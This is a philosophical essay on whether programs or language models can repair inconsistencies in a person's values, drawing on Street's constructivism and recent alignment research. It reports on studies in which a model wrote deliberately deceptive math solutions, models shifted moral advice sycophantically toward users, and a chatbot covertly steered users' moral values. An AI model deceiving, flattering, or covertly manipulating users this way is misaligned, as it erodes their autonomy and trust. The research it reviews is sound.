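This measure penalises unusual combinations of answers as well as contradictory ones, so its kind of coherence differs from the kind that repair algorithms usually aim for. Someone who has mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup with fries has not contradicted herself, but her answers are as incoherent as the measure allows because they never occur together under the prior.

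To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling:

1. Start with any answer to each question.
2. Pick a question at random.
3. Draw a new answer to it, using the prior's probabilities given all the other current answers.
4. Repeat many times, possibly with the probabilities sharpened so that likely answers win more often.

If this process can get from any set of answers to any other, then in the long run the time it spends on each set depends only on how coherent that set is, not on the starting answers. This helps when a model is doing arithmetic, since its first answers may be wrong. But if the starting answers were a person's moral judgments, a long enough run would erase their influence on the result. The basic procedure has no equivalent of the faithfulness score in Beisbart and colleagues' model. A designer could hold some of the person's judgments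 fixed, but would then have to choose which ones.

### What the theory proves

The main guarantee assumes that every question has a correct answer and that the program knows the answers to N randomly chosen questions. The program picks a set of answers by balancing how many known answers it matches against how coherent it is. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of correct answers in that set is at least

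1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

where G is −2 times the coherence of the correct answers, plus about 1.44. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the prior finds the correct answers easier to predict. With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, it promises at least 54% accuracy if the correct answers have a coherence of −50, but only 10% if they have a coherence of −200.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the prior with the best guarantee of this type is the one closest to the process that produces the correct answers. They argue that an ordinary pretrained language model is the best approximation available. They note that the guarantee is a worst-case lower bound, so a method with a better bound can still do worse on typical problems.

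In their main experiment, they applied the procedure to school mathematics problems, using a small model with about a billion parameters. They ran it for 40 rounds on 100 problems, and repeated this 100 times with different problems. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On problems that were not part of the procedure, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. In early tests the model had sometimes settled on answers that were coherent but often wrong, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using only the original prompt.

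Average accuracy was higher, at 45.9%, in each run's best round, which came about halfway through. But identifying that round requires the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early if accuracy or readability begins to decline. A designer can do this for arithmetic by checking some of the answers.

Another experiment used groups of about five related mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions for some groups and deliberately wrong but convincing solutions for others. A much smaller model then evaluated them. When it scored solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But the honest solutions in a group predicted each other better than the deceptive ones did. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a false argument has to leave out truths that would expose it, and so fits badly with other material on the same topic.

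### Why better arithmetic does not mean better values

The explanation for the deception result depends on the fact that correct solutions to related mathematical problems have to agree, so a wrong solution is likely to clash with something. But two people with opposite views about whether parents should get priority for kidneys can both have their facts right, and each can fit their view into a consistent set of values.

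The guarantee also requires known correct answers, and nobody has a list of these for a person's values. A designer could use the person's own stated judgments instead, but if the person needs a repair, some of those judgments are mistaken, and the program would have to identify the mistaken ones before it could rely on the rest.

Even if a Humean constructivist accepted "what follows from her standpoint" as the correct answer, the guarantee would be weakest for people with unusual values. Ann's devotion to counting grass is consistent, but a model trained on ordinary human writing would predict it poorly, and the most coherent set of answers would probably leave it out. The program would score this as an improvement, but Ann would lose the aim on which her reasons depend.

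Qiu and colleagues note that a designer can choose the prior to favour different traits. They recommend a pretrained model for truthfulness and suggest a model that has already had safety training for value alignment. Choosing the prior this way may be sensible for making a chatbot behave consistently, but if the answers are a person's values, it lets the designer choose what those values should resemble.

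A small experiment shows how pressure for coherence can remove differences that someone might want to keep. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. After 2,048 rounds of resampling, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones, which shows that the more common style does not necessarily prevail. An answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers acknowledge that they chose the set-up with the clearest result and that two others were less consistent. The change was also only in style. Still, many people apply impartial rules at work and put loyalty first at home, and it would be a mistake to treat that difference as a contradiction.

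Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic about ethics. They write that people recognised slavery as immoral by seeing that it was inconsistent with principles of innate human rights. This plausibly describes someone who accepted those principles and still defended slavery. But a slaveholder who rejected universal rights would not have been inconsistent in this way, and would have needed some other reason to change.

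### Principles written by a company

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, uses reflective equilibrium to describe how companies train language models and to suggest improvements. Developers begin with a model that has absorbed a messy mixture of human judgments, filter and correct its behaviour, and test the results against general principles. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its own replies to fit a written list of principles. Brophy thinks this closely resembles wide reflective equilibrium, with the important difference that the principles stay fixed. He proposes that developers also revise a principle when it conflicts with firm judgments about cases.

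This would make the training more like reflective equilibrium, but the judgments and principles would still belong to the company and the people it consults. When someone uses the finished model to examine her own values, its answers will already reflect other people's adjustments.

### Interviewing the person

A more direct approach is to have a language model interview someone, put what she says into a statement of her values, and ask whether she accepts it. The best-known example is Moral Graph Elicitation, described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Participants talk with a chatbot about how an AI should respond in a difficult situation, such as when someone considering an abortion asks it for advice. The chatbot helps each of them write a "values card", a short description of what they think matters in that situation. They also compare pairs of cards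 and say whether one is wiser than the other. These comparisons form a graph that developers could use to guide a model.

In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards and said they better understood what was important to them. This is encouraging, because a participant who disliked her card had every opportunity to say so. But a warm and fairly general description of a person's values is easy to accept, and she might also have accepted a different card written from the same conversation. The graph also combines many people's judgments. Others may judge another card wiser than hers, but that alone doesn't make it a better account of her own reasons.

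*AI and My Values* (2026) uses a better check on whether a description fits. A model draws up a profile of someone's values from her casual chats, partly by answering a 57-item questionnaire on her behalf. She then compares charts of profiles in pairs without knowing their source. Some pairs show a profile and its opposite, and one shows the model's profile and the profile from her own answers to the questionnaire. Rejecting an opposite profile is easy, so the comparison with her own answers is the more demanding test. She sees the labels and the model's reasons for each answer only after choosing, which is sensible because a well-written explanation might otherwise persuade her that the model's profile was right.

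Other systems ask people about particular cases. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) presents a system that uses a language model to help people reflect on examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explain what they approve of. The system then builds a separate reward model for each person. Two studies, with 30 participants in total, covered respectful behaviour and ethical decisions by driverless cars. Participants had quite different ideas of good behaviour, and the system could learn these individual views.

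In a later version, from *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a second language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new examples on the person's behalf. In studies with 30 participants, this was 9–12% more accurate than a similar method without the reflective conversation, so the conversations contain useful information about what people will approve of. But people may not have held those preferences before the conversation. According to the paper, preferences are "rarely pre-defined artifacts waiting to be extracted" and often form while people reflect.

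A Humean constructivist could accept this, since the views a person reaches by reflection are also part of her standpoint. But she might have reached a different view from the same starting values if the chatbot had asked other questions.

These systems also stop short of reflective equilibrium. They count as successful if people recognise themselves in a description or if a model can predict people's judgments, and a description can be accurate because it records a contradiction. To bring a person's views into equilibrium, the chatbot would have to point out that her principle conflicts with her judgment about the parent, suggest several ways to resolve the conflict, and check each one against other cases.

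*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that moral assistants risk becoming echo chambers if they only tell users how to follow their own principles, and that such assistants can't do much to improve anyone's morals. A constructivist would measure improvement by the person's own standards. But even by those standards, an assistant would fail the woman if it applied her principle about years of life and never asked about parents.

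### Can a model tell what fits someone else's values?

An interviewer that proposes revisions has to judge which of a person's views belong together. Researchers have rarely tested this ability. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models. Three quarters of them compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 19% tested whether instructions could get a model to judge by a different moral outlook, and only three papers tested whether models recognise that they need more information. A high score on most of these tests therefore shows that a model can predict common opinions, which is of limited use for a person whose opinions are uncommon.

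Interviewers also have to notice what matters in a long and untidy conversation. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had six models and a group of ordinary people analyse short moral scenarios, then asked other people to choose the better of two analyses. On scenarios from earlier research, which mostly state the morally important facts plainly, no model did worse than the human group on any measure. The researchers then wrote new scenarios with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the human group at identifying what mattered. The lowest-scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons with the human analyses on that measure.

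All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may do much better. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the six, because the researchers picked the best human response to each scenario. More importantly for repair, the test did not measure whether a model could pick out what mattered to one particular person, because the judges were members of the public who chose the analysis they found better.

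Two other studies did give models a set of values to follow. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), models had to keep to one ethical stance across scenarios that differed only slightly, but they failed to stay consistent with their earlier answers. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared a stated profile of values with the values that models expressed in dialogue. Having the models deliberate first made the match worse for most of them and improved it only for Gemini 3 Flash.

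*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* also tests a repair system called VIVALDI. One component checks a draft for values that are missing, too prominent, or contrary to the profile. Another rewrites the draft, and a third measures again how well it matches the profile. With GPT-4o, the best results came from rewriting the final dialogue without changing the reasoning behind it. This is a reasonable way to make a chatbot's replies fit a profile, but a person who wants to know why she should give up a judgment needs the reasoning to fit her values too.

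### Order, length and the user's opinion

The largest of these tests measures whether a model's moral advice changes when it shouldn't. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A simulated user described one of 200 dilemmas and gave one reason for an action and one against it. The researchers varied the order of the reasons, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user first stated an opinion, and whether the user later added something relevant or irrelevant. Another model rated each final answer from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters in 86% of a sample.

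| What changed | Effect on the final advice |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant remarks, such as talk about the weather | No model changed its advice |
| Order of the two reasons | Advice reversed in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model |
| One message or two | Advice reversed in 10–24% of cases |
| The user's stated opinion | GPT and both Gemini models moved 2–6.5% of the scale towards it on average; Claude did not move significantly |

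The order effect usually favoured whichever reason came last, and was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. None of the models passed every test. They did handle irrelevant remarks well, so not every change to the conversation alters their advice.

An assistant's judgments can also be too stable. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, Claude's judgments barely changed when the user gave a new and relevant reason for an action, though they did change in response to reasons against it. Someone examining her values needs an assistant that ignores the order of her remarks but takes new reasons seriously, whether they support an action or count against it.

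Tennant and colleagues treat the user's opinion as morally irrelevant, and they call it moral deliberative sycophancy when a model adapts both its verdict and its justifications to that opinion. For a Humean constructivist, however, a person's opinion is evidence of what she values. If the woman says at the start that the parent should get the kidney, a chatbot helping her work out her own view should take that into account. But it would be wrong to give her opening opinion more weight than it has in her standpoint and then look for arguments to support it. Order and length are easier cases, since her values don't depend on which of two reasons she typed last.

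### Measuring consistency with another model

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked models to work through moral questions in four steps. For each step, a separate model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps about 55–58% of the time. Only 16–18% of the chains of reasoning kept the same leading theory throughout.

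Switching between theories is weak evidence that the models reason incoherently, because the leading theory was usually only slightly ahead. In the average results for each step, the highest-scoring theory had fewer than 30 points, and an even split would give each theory 20. A slight change in emphasis could therefore count as a switch. Mixing theories also seems to help. In a related experiment, models that reasoned step by step gave the expected answer 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any theory, and 53.4% when they had to keep to one. Most people likewise care about consequences, promises and character, so a program that used only one theory would misrepresent them.

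Huang and colleagues propose a measure called Moral Representation Consistency, which correlates fairly strongly (r = 0.715) with another model's ratings of how coherent the reasoning is. It is less clear that people would agree with those ratings. The model gave most of the switches between theories low ratings for justification, but human annotators said the switches they reviewed were logically justified in 94.4% of their judgments. The annotators reviewed only a small sample and may have applied a looser standard. Still, a designer who measured coherence by a model's ratings could end up repairing reasoning that people find sensible.

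Even a perfect measure of this kind would show only that the model's reasoning was consistent with itself. A model could reason consistently from values the person doesn't hold.

### How these shifts would affect a repair

Suppose the woman tells a chatbot her principle about years of life, and a few messages later describes her judgment about the parent. She then asks which of the two fits better with everything else she has said. A model that gives more weight to the latest consideration would be more likely to favour her judgment, or her principle if she had mentioned that last. The order of her messages could therefore change which one it advises her to give up, even though her values are the same.

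A long interview would involve many such decisions. If each of ten decisions independently had a 13% chance of depending on the order of the woman's remarks, there would be a 75% chance that at least one did. With a 22% chance each, this rises to 92%. These figures are only illustrative. Tennant and colleagues used dilemmas with strong reasons on both sides, and order probably matters less when the answer is clearer, but close conflicts are the ones a person would want help with. The decisions are also unlikely to be independent, since the chatbot checks the woman's later views partly against revisions she has already accepted. One order effect could therefore influence several later proposals.

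A designer can reduce the problem by putting all the person's relevant statements into one message, asking the model about them in several orders, and leaving the decision to the person whenever the answers differ. This would catch advice that changes with the order, but it would miss a consistent bias. For example, a model that always gave general principles priority over particular judgments would give the same answer in every order.

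A person's agreement does not settle whether a proposal fits her values, because the conversation can change them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered study of 200 adults, found that talking to a chatbot introduced as a thinking partner temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal values, compared with reading a fixed AI-written answer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested deliberate persuasion. Its chatbot was instructed to act as a coach "with neutral position" while trying to raise low ratings of how immoral an act was and lower high ones, without openly stating the direction.

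If the woman accepts a chatbot's proposal to give up her judgment about the parent, she may have recognised what she valued all along, or the chatbot may have talked her into it. Asking her again a week later would help detect persuasion only if its effect had worn off. A better check would be to adapt Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of offering people both an axiom and its opposite. Researchers could randomly split people who report the same conflict into two equal groups, and have the chatbot argue for giving up the principle in one group and the judgment in the other. If most people in both groups accepted the chatbot's proposal, their acceptance would be poor evidence that either repair followed from their values.

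## Does a person's standpoint itself say which judgment should give way?

If a person's agreement doesn't make a repair correct, something else must. A Humean constructivist holds that a repair is correct if the rest of what the person values counts against the judgment she gives up but not against the one she keeps. Such a repair is hard to find for the job candidate, who prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A.

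### Coherence rules out combinations

Street's traveller thinks that she must get to Rome immediately and that only a plane will do, but that she has no reason to board one. In *Constructivism About Reasons*, Southwood describes two readings of the rule she breaks, a distinction from the philosopher John Broome. On the narrow-scope reading, her first two judgments require her to judge that she has a reason to board a plane. On the wide-scope reading, the rule only requires her not to hold all three judgments together. She can satisfy it by accepting that she has a reason to board, or by deciding that Rome can wait. Alex Worsnip, in a 2021 book, likewise treats incoherence as a fault in a combination of attitudes rather than in any one of them.

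The wide reading is attractive when someone's aim is bad. In a related argument, Southwood uses the example of a man who intends to kill you and believes he can do it only by putting arsenic in your coffee. The man could become coherent by deciding to use the arsenic or, equally well, by giving up his intention to kill you.

However, wide-scope rules are a problem for Street. Southwood points out that a person's attitudes together with such rules "never entail anything", because she can always satisfy a rule by changing some other attitude. Even Ann's reason to buy a calculator would no longer follow from her devotion to counting grass, since she could give up counting instead. Street therefore needs narrow-scope rules, at least for means and ends.

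A narrow-scope version of transitivity would not help the job candidate. It would require anyone who prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, to prefer the first to the third. Her comparisons trigger this rule three times:

| She prefers | So she must prefer | This contradicts her preference for |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, and B to C | A to C | C over A |
| B to C, and C to A | B to A | A over B |
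| C to A, and A to B | C to B | B over C |

If she obeyed all three requirements, she would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is the same cycle reversed. So the wide reading doesn't single out any of her comparisons, and the narrow reading counts against all of them.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. Suppose someone believes both that her train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten. The time listed in the timetable gives her good reason to give up one of these beliefs. If she goes by the timetable, her beliefs will become coherent anyway, so a further reason to be coherent would add nothing.

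For a Humean constructivist, nothing outside a person's standpoint makes her values correct, so she has no external standard to check them against. But if transitivity isn't part of what it is to value something, the candidate has a reason to remove the cycle in her preferences only if it threatens something else she cares about, such as keeping the money she would pay the dean in bribes. That gives her a reason to change one of her comparisons but doesn't settle which one.

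### Testing each comparison by the rest

On Street's definition, a judgment about reasons is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other judgments. If the candidate accepts transitivity and has no other relevant attitudes, each of her comparisons fails this test, because the other two imply its opposite. If she dropped everything that failed, she would have no comparisons left.

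No other test could do better with the same information. If we rename the jobs so that A becomes B, B becomes C, and C becomes A, then her preference for A over B becomes a preference for B over C, B over C becomes C over A, and C over A becomes A over B. These are the same three comparisons she started with. So any rule that uses only the pattern of her comparisons must either keep all three or change all three, and a rule that keeps only two must be using other information.

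Something as trivial as the order of the tests can decide which judgment gives way. If she tests one comparison at a time and stops as soon as the rest are consistent, she loses whichever one she tests first. Greif makes a similar point about Joe, who values his long-term health and also enjoys smoking. Whichever of the two Joe starts from, it follows that he should give up the other.

*Aligning with the Good* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2015) compares this kind of scrutiny to Neurath's boat, whose sailors must rebuild it at sea and can replace any plank only while standing on others. Suppose someone thinks that dancing is worthless, but also that her desire to dance is a reason to go to a party. She can use the first judgment to reject the second, or she can come to think that dancing is worthwhile after all and keep her reason to go.

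The constructivist's best hope is that real people have many more attitudes than this. Suppose the candidate has long believed that money should not determine what she does with her life, and once turned down a well-paid career for that reason. This belief counts against her preference for C over A, which depends on pay, and so supports the ranking A, B, C. That would be a discovery about her standpoint that a program could not make from her three comparisons alone. But she may also have promised to help pay for her brother's education, which supports C over A, and someone then has to weigh the belief against the promise.

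### Stronger and deeper judgments

Street would let the deeper judgment prevail, meaning the stronger and more central one. She denies that this brings in a value from outside the person's standpoint. She argues that the question is about this particular person's reasons, and that a person's strongest and most central values are in an important sense who she is. Berker replies in *Applications in Metaethics* that getting from who someone is to what she has reason to do takes a further evaluative judgment, and finds it misleading to say that a standpoint "entails" a conclusion when the conclusion depends on weighing some of the standpoint's judgments against others.

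Street says the rule about necessary means is part of valuing itself, and Greif tests whether a rule giving priority to stronger values could be too. If it were, Joe, who values his health more but reasons from his enjoyment of smoking, would not be valuing anything. Yet he plainly values smoking. Street also wants to allow that Joe could underestimate how much his health matters to him, but if the priority rule were part of valuing, he would have stopped valuing rather than made a mistake. This is a convincing argument that the rule is not part of valuing itself. But Joe may think that his stronger values should prevail, as many people do, and in that case the rule is part of his standpoint.

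Applying the rule also requires a way to measure depth, though sometimes no scale is needed. If the candidate says she is least sure of C over A, a program can reverse that comparison without measuring how much less sure she is. A single cycle with one clearly weakest comparison is therefore the easiest case for a constructivist.

Other cases require numbers that the person may not have. Suppose two of her judgments conflict. She rates the first 9 for strength and the second 6, but the first supports only two of her other judgments, while the second supports eight. If a point of strength counts as much as one supported judgment, the totals are 11 and 14, and the second judgment is deeper. If a point of strength counts three times as much, the totals are 29 and 26, and the first is deeper. Street doesn't say how much strength counts relative to centrality, and most people would have no idea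 how to weigh the two in their own case.

It is also unclear how one strong value compares with several weaker ones. Greif describes a closeted lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with her religion, her moral disapproval of homosexuality and her fear of rejection. Suppose she rates her orientation at 8 and the other three at 5, 4 and 3. If the strongest attitude prevails, she should live as a lesbian. If a program adds up the attitudes on each side, the total is 12 against 8, and she should not. She might also regard her fear of rejection as something other people have done to her rather than as one of her values, and the program can't decide whether it is one by measuring how strong the fear is.

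Depth can also change over time. Street discusses a smoker named Alex, who may be underestimating how much his future health matters to him, given what he hopes to accomplish in his seventies. Greif asks what happens if Alex considers all this, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. He may be making a mistake about his values, or he may have just changed them, and Greif finds nothing in Street's theory that could distinguish the two. If Alex later regrets every cigarette and keeps saving for his projects, he probably still cares about them. But this evidence supports that conclusion only if we assume that his regret shows what he values and his smoking does not.

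### Preferences about preferences

A person may also have views about how to resolve conflicts among her preferences. She may want to trust the answers she gave when rested, or wish she cared less about money. These preferences about her own preferences are called meta-preferences. A program that took its repair rule from them would use her rule instead of the designer's.

niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, asks whether adding a preference to someone's set is a bigger change than removing one. The discussion attached to the essay includes the idea that the person's meta-preferences should have some say in how a program resolves conflicts. It also suggests that removing a preference could count as 1.5 times as bad as adding one. If such a penalty came from the person, it could matter when some of her comparisons are missing. It can't break a simple three-way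 cycle, because reversing any of the three comparisons removes one preference and adds its opposite, at a cost of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 each time. To choose between them, a meta-preference has to refer to something that distinguishes the comparisons, such as what she based them on or when she made them.

Suppose the candidate has two meta-preferences of this kind. She wants to distrust preferences that depend on money, so the program should reverse C over A, which puts A first. She also wants to trust her recent answers more than her older ones, so the program should reverse A over B, the first comparison she made, which puts B first. To choose between these rules, the program needs her preference between them. If her views about that conflict too, it needs her views about those views, and so on.

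This regress can end with an answer if, at some level, she has only one relevant view or is much surer of one than of the other. But people tend to run out of views as the questions become more abstract. Many have an opinion on whether to trust their feelings about money, but hardly anyone has one on how to choose between two theories of which feelings to trust. Her meta-preferences could even form a cycle. She might trust rested answers over recent ones, recent ones over confident ones, and confident ones over rested ones. The argument about renaming would then apply again one level up.

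A designer could stop the regress by giving priority to the person's highest-level view. But people aren't always more committed to their higher-level views. A father may think that reason should guide him more than affection does, and still be far more committed to his children than to this opinion.

Greif doubts that people normally have any judgment about the order in which to consider their values, and concludes that on Street's theory people without one would have no reasons at all. That conclusion is too strong. Ann can have a reason to buy a calculator without such a judgment, since nothing she values counts against buying one. When a person lacks a judgment about the order, their standpoint leaves unsettled only the conflicts that depend on it.

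Philosophers also disagree about whether policies for deliberating are part of a person's standpoint. Mitchell-Yellin discusses an argument by Michael Bratman that uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the Free French. Bratman thinks the young man can commit himself to one side without judging that anyone else in his place would be wrong to choose the other. On this view, a standpoint includes commitments of the will as well as judgments about what is valuable.

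Mitchell-Yellin answers that value judgments are enough if we count only judgments about things the person actually values. Someone can judge a life of meditation on a mountaintop worthwhile without wanting to live it, so a repair program should not treat everything a person considers worthwhile as one of her values. Sartre's example also suggests that some priorities don't exist until the person decides. Before the young man chose, his standpoint may have contained no answer for a program to find.

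### Agreeing with the result

A designer might skip these questions, produce a repair, and ask the person whether she stands by it. Her answer is useful evidence, since she knows much about herself that the program doesn't. If she rejects a ranking with A first, something she values probably counts against it. The students who reconsidered their conflicting investment choices ended up with slightly more stable answers, so people's revisions are not simply arbitrary.

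However, the repair she agrees to can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a program tells the candidate that she prefers B to C and C to A, and asks whether she therefore prefers B to A. If she agrees, her ranking is B, C, A, which is consistent, so none of her remaining comparisons gives her a reason to object. If the program had started with her preferences for A over B and B over C, she could have ended up with A, B, C and been just as satisfied.

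Greif gives an abstract example of how far such a process can take someone. A person starts with a standpoint of five judgments, from which five reasons follow. She then makes mistakes in two rounds of reflection. In the first she gives up a judgment she should have kept, and in the second she gives up another and adopts a new one. Four reasons follow from her new standpoint, none of them among the original five. Greif made up the lists, so they don't show how often this happens. But the person could sincerely agree with the final result, and her agreement would not reveal the mistakes that led to it.

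People can also judge a change differently before and after it. Greif imagines a former Ku Klux Klan member who deeply regrets joining. Suppose that when he joined, he had no false beliefs about other races and no values that counted strongly against racism. On Street's view, he had no conclusive reason to stay out, however much he regrets it now. If a program had proposed that he give up his racism, he would have rejected the change beforehand and endorsed it afterwards. A Humean constructivist has no third standpoint from which to decide which judgment counts.

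The designer can reduce these problems by showing the person all the possible repairs before she accepts any. If she prefers one and can explain why in terms of her other values, her preference is much better evidence than her agreement to a single proposal. If she would have agreed to any of the three on its own, her agreement doesn't support the one she happened to see.

### Conflicts that a person may want to keep

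All of these methods look for the judgment that should give way. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, argue that in some conflicts neither side should give way. They define a person as ambivalent if she wants something, also wants its opposite, and doesn't judge that either would be better. Their main example is someone deciding whether to have a child. She wants to care for someone from the beginning of their life, but she also wants her freedom and worries about the world the child would live in.

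They argue that her inconsistent desires are fitting, because it is fitting to want what is good, and both having a child and not having one would be good in some ways. A person who wanted only one would be missing what is good about the other. Beliefs are different, because a claim and its negation can't both be true.

Feldman and Hazlett then ask when it is reasonable to leave such a conflict unresolved, and describe four situations:

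- The two options seem equally good.
- They involve values that seem impossible to compare.
- The question is too complicated for anyone to expect her to know the answer.
- The choice would change her values, so that she has no stable standard to judge it by.

She may still have to act, but Feldman and Hazlett point out that she can do so without resolving her ambivalence. For example, someone who can't decide whether to eat an éclair can flip a coin and still be ambivalent afterwards.

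The philosopher Harry Frankfurt holds that ambivalence is never desirable for its own sake, and that a person should try to become wholehearted by siding with one of her conflicting desires. Feldman and Hazlett reply that this can make things worse. If a woman who is ambivalent about having a child sides with having one and dismisses her opposing desire as a passing fear, that desire may well remain, and she will then feel alienated from it. If she is committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line, siding completely with either would betray something that makes her who she is.

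Their argument assumes that some things really are good, which a Humean constructivist would accept only in the sense that someone values them. But they also argue that if both options seem good from a person's own perspective, it is reasonable for her to want both, and a constructivist can use that version of the argument.

Ambivalence does not justify the job candidate's cycle. Feldman and Hazlett say that something can be both good and bad, but deny that it can be both best and worst. The candidate's comparisons are overall judgments about which job is better, so the argument supports her mixed feelings about prestige and pay, but not the three comparisons she bases on them. Her ambivalence does suggest a repair that ranking algorithms exclude, in which she keeps both desires and withdraws her judgments about which job is better. She would have to drop at least two comparisons to leave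 A and C unranked, because if she dropped only C over A, the other two would still imply A over C. A program that minimises changes would therefore reverse one comparison instead.

Some conflicts are only apparent and need no repair. Feldman and Hazlett discuss Frank Jackson's example of a lecturer who would like wine with dinner but couldn't mark a set of logic exercises afterwards if he drank it. He ranks marking the exercises first, drinking the wine second, and doing neither last. This ranking is consistent, but a program that recorded only that he wanted the wine and wanted to go without it would wrongly report a contradiction.

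### Where the standards come from

Southwood's main objection to Street is that the essential part of constructivism is its standards of correct reasoning, not the standpoint. The same attitudes can support different conclusions, depending on whether we reason from them by rules of coherence, rules of deliberation or more substantive norms. Southwood therefore defines constructivism as the view that correct reasoning explains what reasons people have. If Southwood is right, whoever chooses the standards for a repair program has a large part in determining its results, even if every value in it comes from the user.

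Street answers that nobody chooses the standards, because they are part of what it is to value something. Southwood doubts this, since we can easily imagine people who violate a valid rule of reasoning and still have the attitudes in question. His doubt is less convincing for the traveller to Rome, who seems not to have understood her own judgment. It is very convincing for transitivity, because the job candidate obviously values prestige and money whether or not her comparisons are transitive.

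A constructivist could reply that the candidate supplies the standard herself if she accepts transitivity. But then transitivity is one more of her attitudes, and she can give it up. She now has four attitudes that conflict, and dropping any one would remove the conflict. The three comparisons are still interchangeable, so dropping transitivity is the only one of these four repairs that treats them all alike. This doesn't show that she should drop it, because she may care about transitivity more than about any of the three jobs. But a program that never offers her this option is built on the assumption that she cares about transitivity more.

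### Too many reasons and too few

Levy's *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a familiar complaint that constructivism gives people both too many reasons and too few. On this view, a coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, and someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even if he would lose nothing by it, may have none. Southwood gives the arsenic example as part of a similar objection. The poisoner seems to acquire a reason to poison your coffee just by forming the intention to kill you. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Street accepts such results, and Southwood considers that hopeless.

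Southwood sketches his own proposal, which begins with reasons that are relative to a standpoint. Saying that the poisoner has such a reason only describes what fits his aim. A constructivist would then also need to explain the reasons people have regardless of their standpoints. A repair program could use the first part of this proposal and report which judgments fit the person's other values, without telling her what she ought to do. A designer could also sensibly program it never to recommend murder, but that rule would reflect the designer's values rather than a discovery about the user.

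Levy adds a different problem. Suppose you think that soup is the right choice for lunch and salad the wrong one, but you also think the reverse. On Street's view, judgments that conflict so directly are not genuine, so neither gives you a reason. Levy finds it implausible that you would then have no reason to order either dish, even though both are cheap and nutritious and you think you should have lunch.

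A constructivist might say that you have a reason to take any means sufficient for your end. Soup or salad would be enough for lunch, so you would have a reason to order either. But Levy points out that this principle would also give a hungry person some reason to kill herself, since that would end the hunger. If we add an exception for means that the person sees no reason to take, Levy argues, consistency requires the same exception for necessary means. Then the traveller who doesn't realise that only a plane will get her to Rome could lose her reason to go there because she sees no reason to board one.

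Levy allows that Street can derive a reason to have either the soup or the salad, because having one of them is necessary for lunch. Levy wants a reason for each dish, but this weaker result seems about right for repair. You have a reason to eat one of them and no reason to prefer either, so you can pick at random. Similarly, if the candidate's other attitudes don't favour any of the three jobs, a program can report that she has reason to take one of them and that her values don't determine which. This is more accurate than a ranking, though it may disappoint her.

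### Four tests for following a standpoint

These arguments suggest four tests that a procedure should pass before anyone describes its output as what follows from a person's standpoint.

A repair procedure should take its priorities from the person whose preferences it repairs. The pattern of her comparisons can't determine which judgment in a simple cycle should give way, so the procedure needs another basis for choosing. If that basis is the designer's preference for recent answers, the conclusion depends partly on the designer's attitudes. The weakness of this requirement is that she may have no relevant priorities until someone asks for them. Asking whether she trusts her feelings about money, for example, could create the priority the question was supposed to measure.

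The conclusions should also hold under reasonable changes to the repair rule. If two rules are equally compatible with everything the candidate values, her values can't support one result over the other. Her preference strengths of 2, 6 and 1 put A first under weighted reversal and B first under least squares, so neither job's first place holds under both rules. Suppose she also prefers each of the three jobs to a fourth, D, by 10 points. Both rules then put D last, as does reversing the fewest answers, so a program could report this with some confidence.

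This test depends on which rules count as reasonable. Every conclusion survives if the designer allows only one rule, and none does if absurd rules are allowed. The test can also be too strict, because if the candidate wants her most recent answers to prevail, it doesn't matter that other rules give different results. The designer should therefore vary only what the candidate's own attitudes leave open, which requires knowing a good deal about them.

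A procedure should be able to leave a conflict unresolved. Someone who is ambivalent about having a child may have no judgment that ought to give way, and a program that must always produce a ranking would have to invent one. But this ability isn't enough, since a program that never repaired anything would also have it and would be useless to a person who wanted help. Some conflicts also expose a person to losses, as when the dean can make the candidate pay to keep a job she already has. The program should tell the person about such losses and let her decide whether to accept them.

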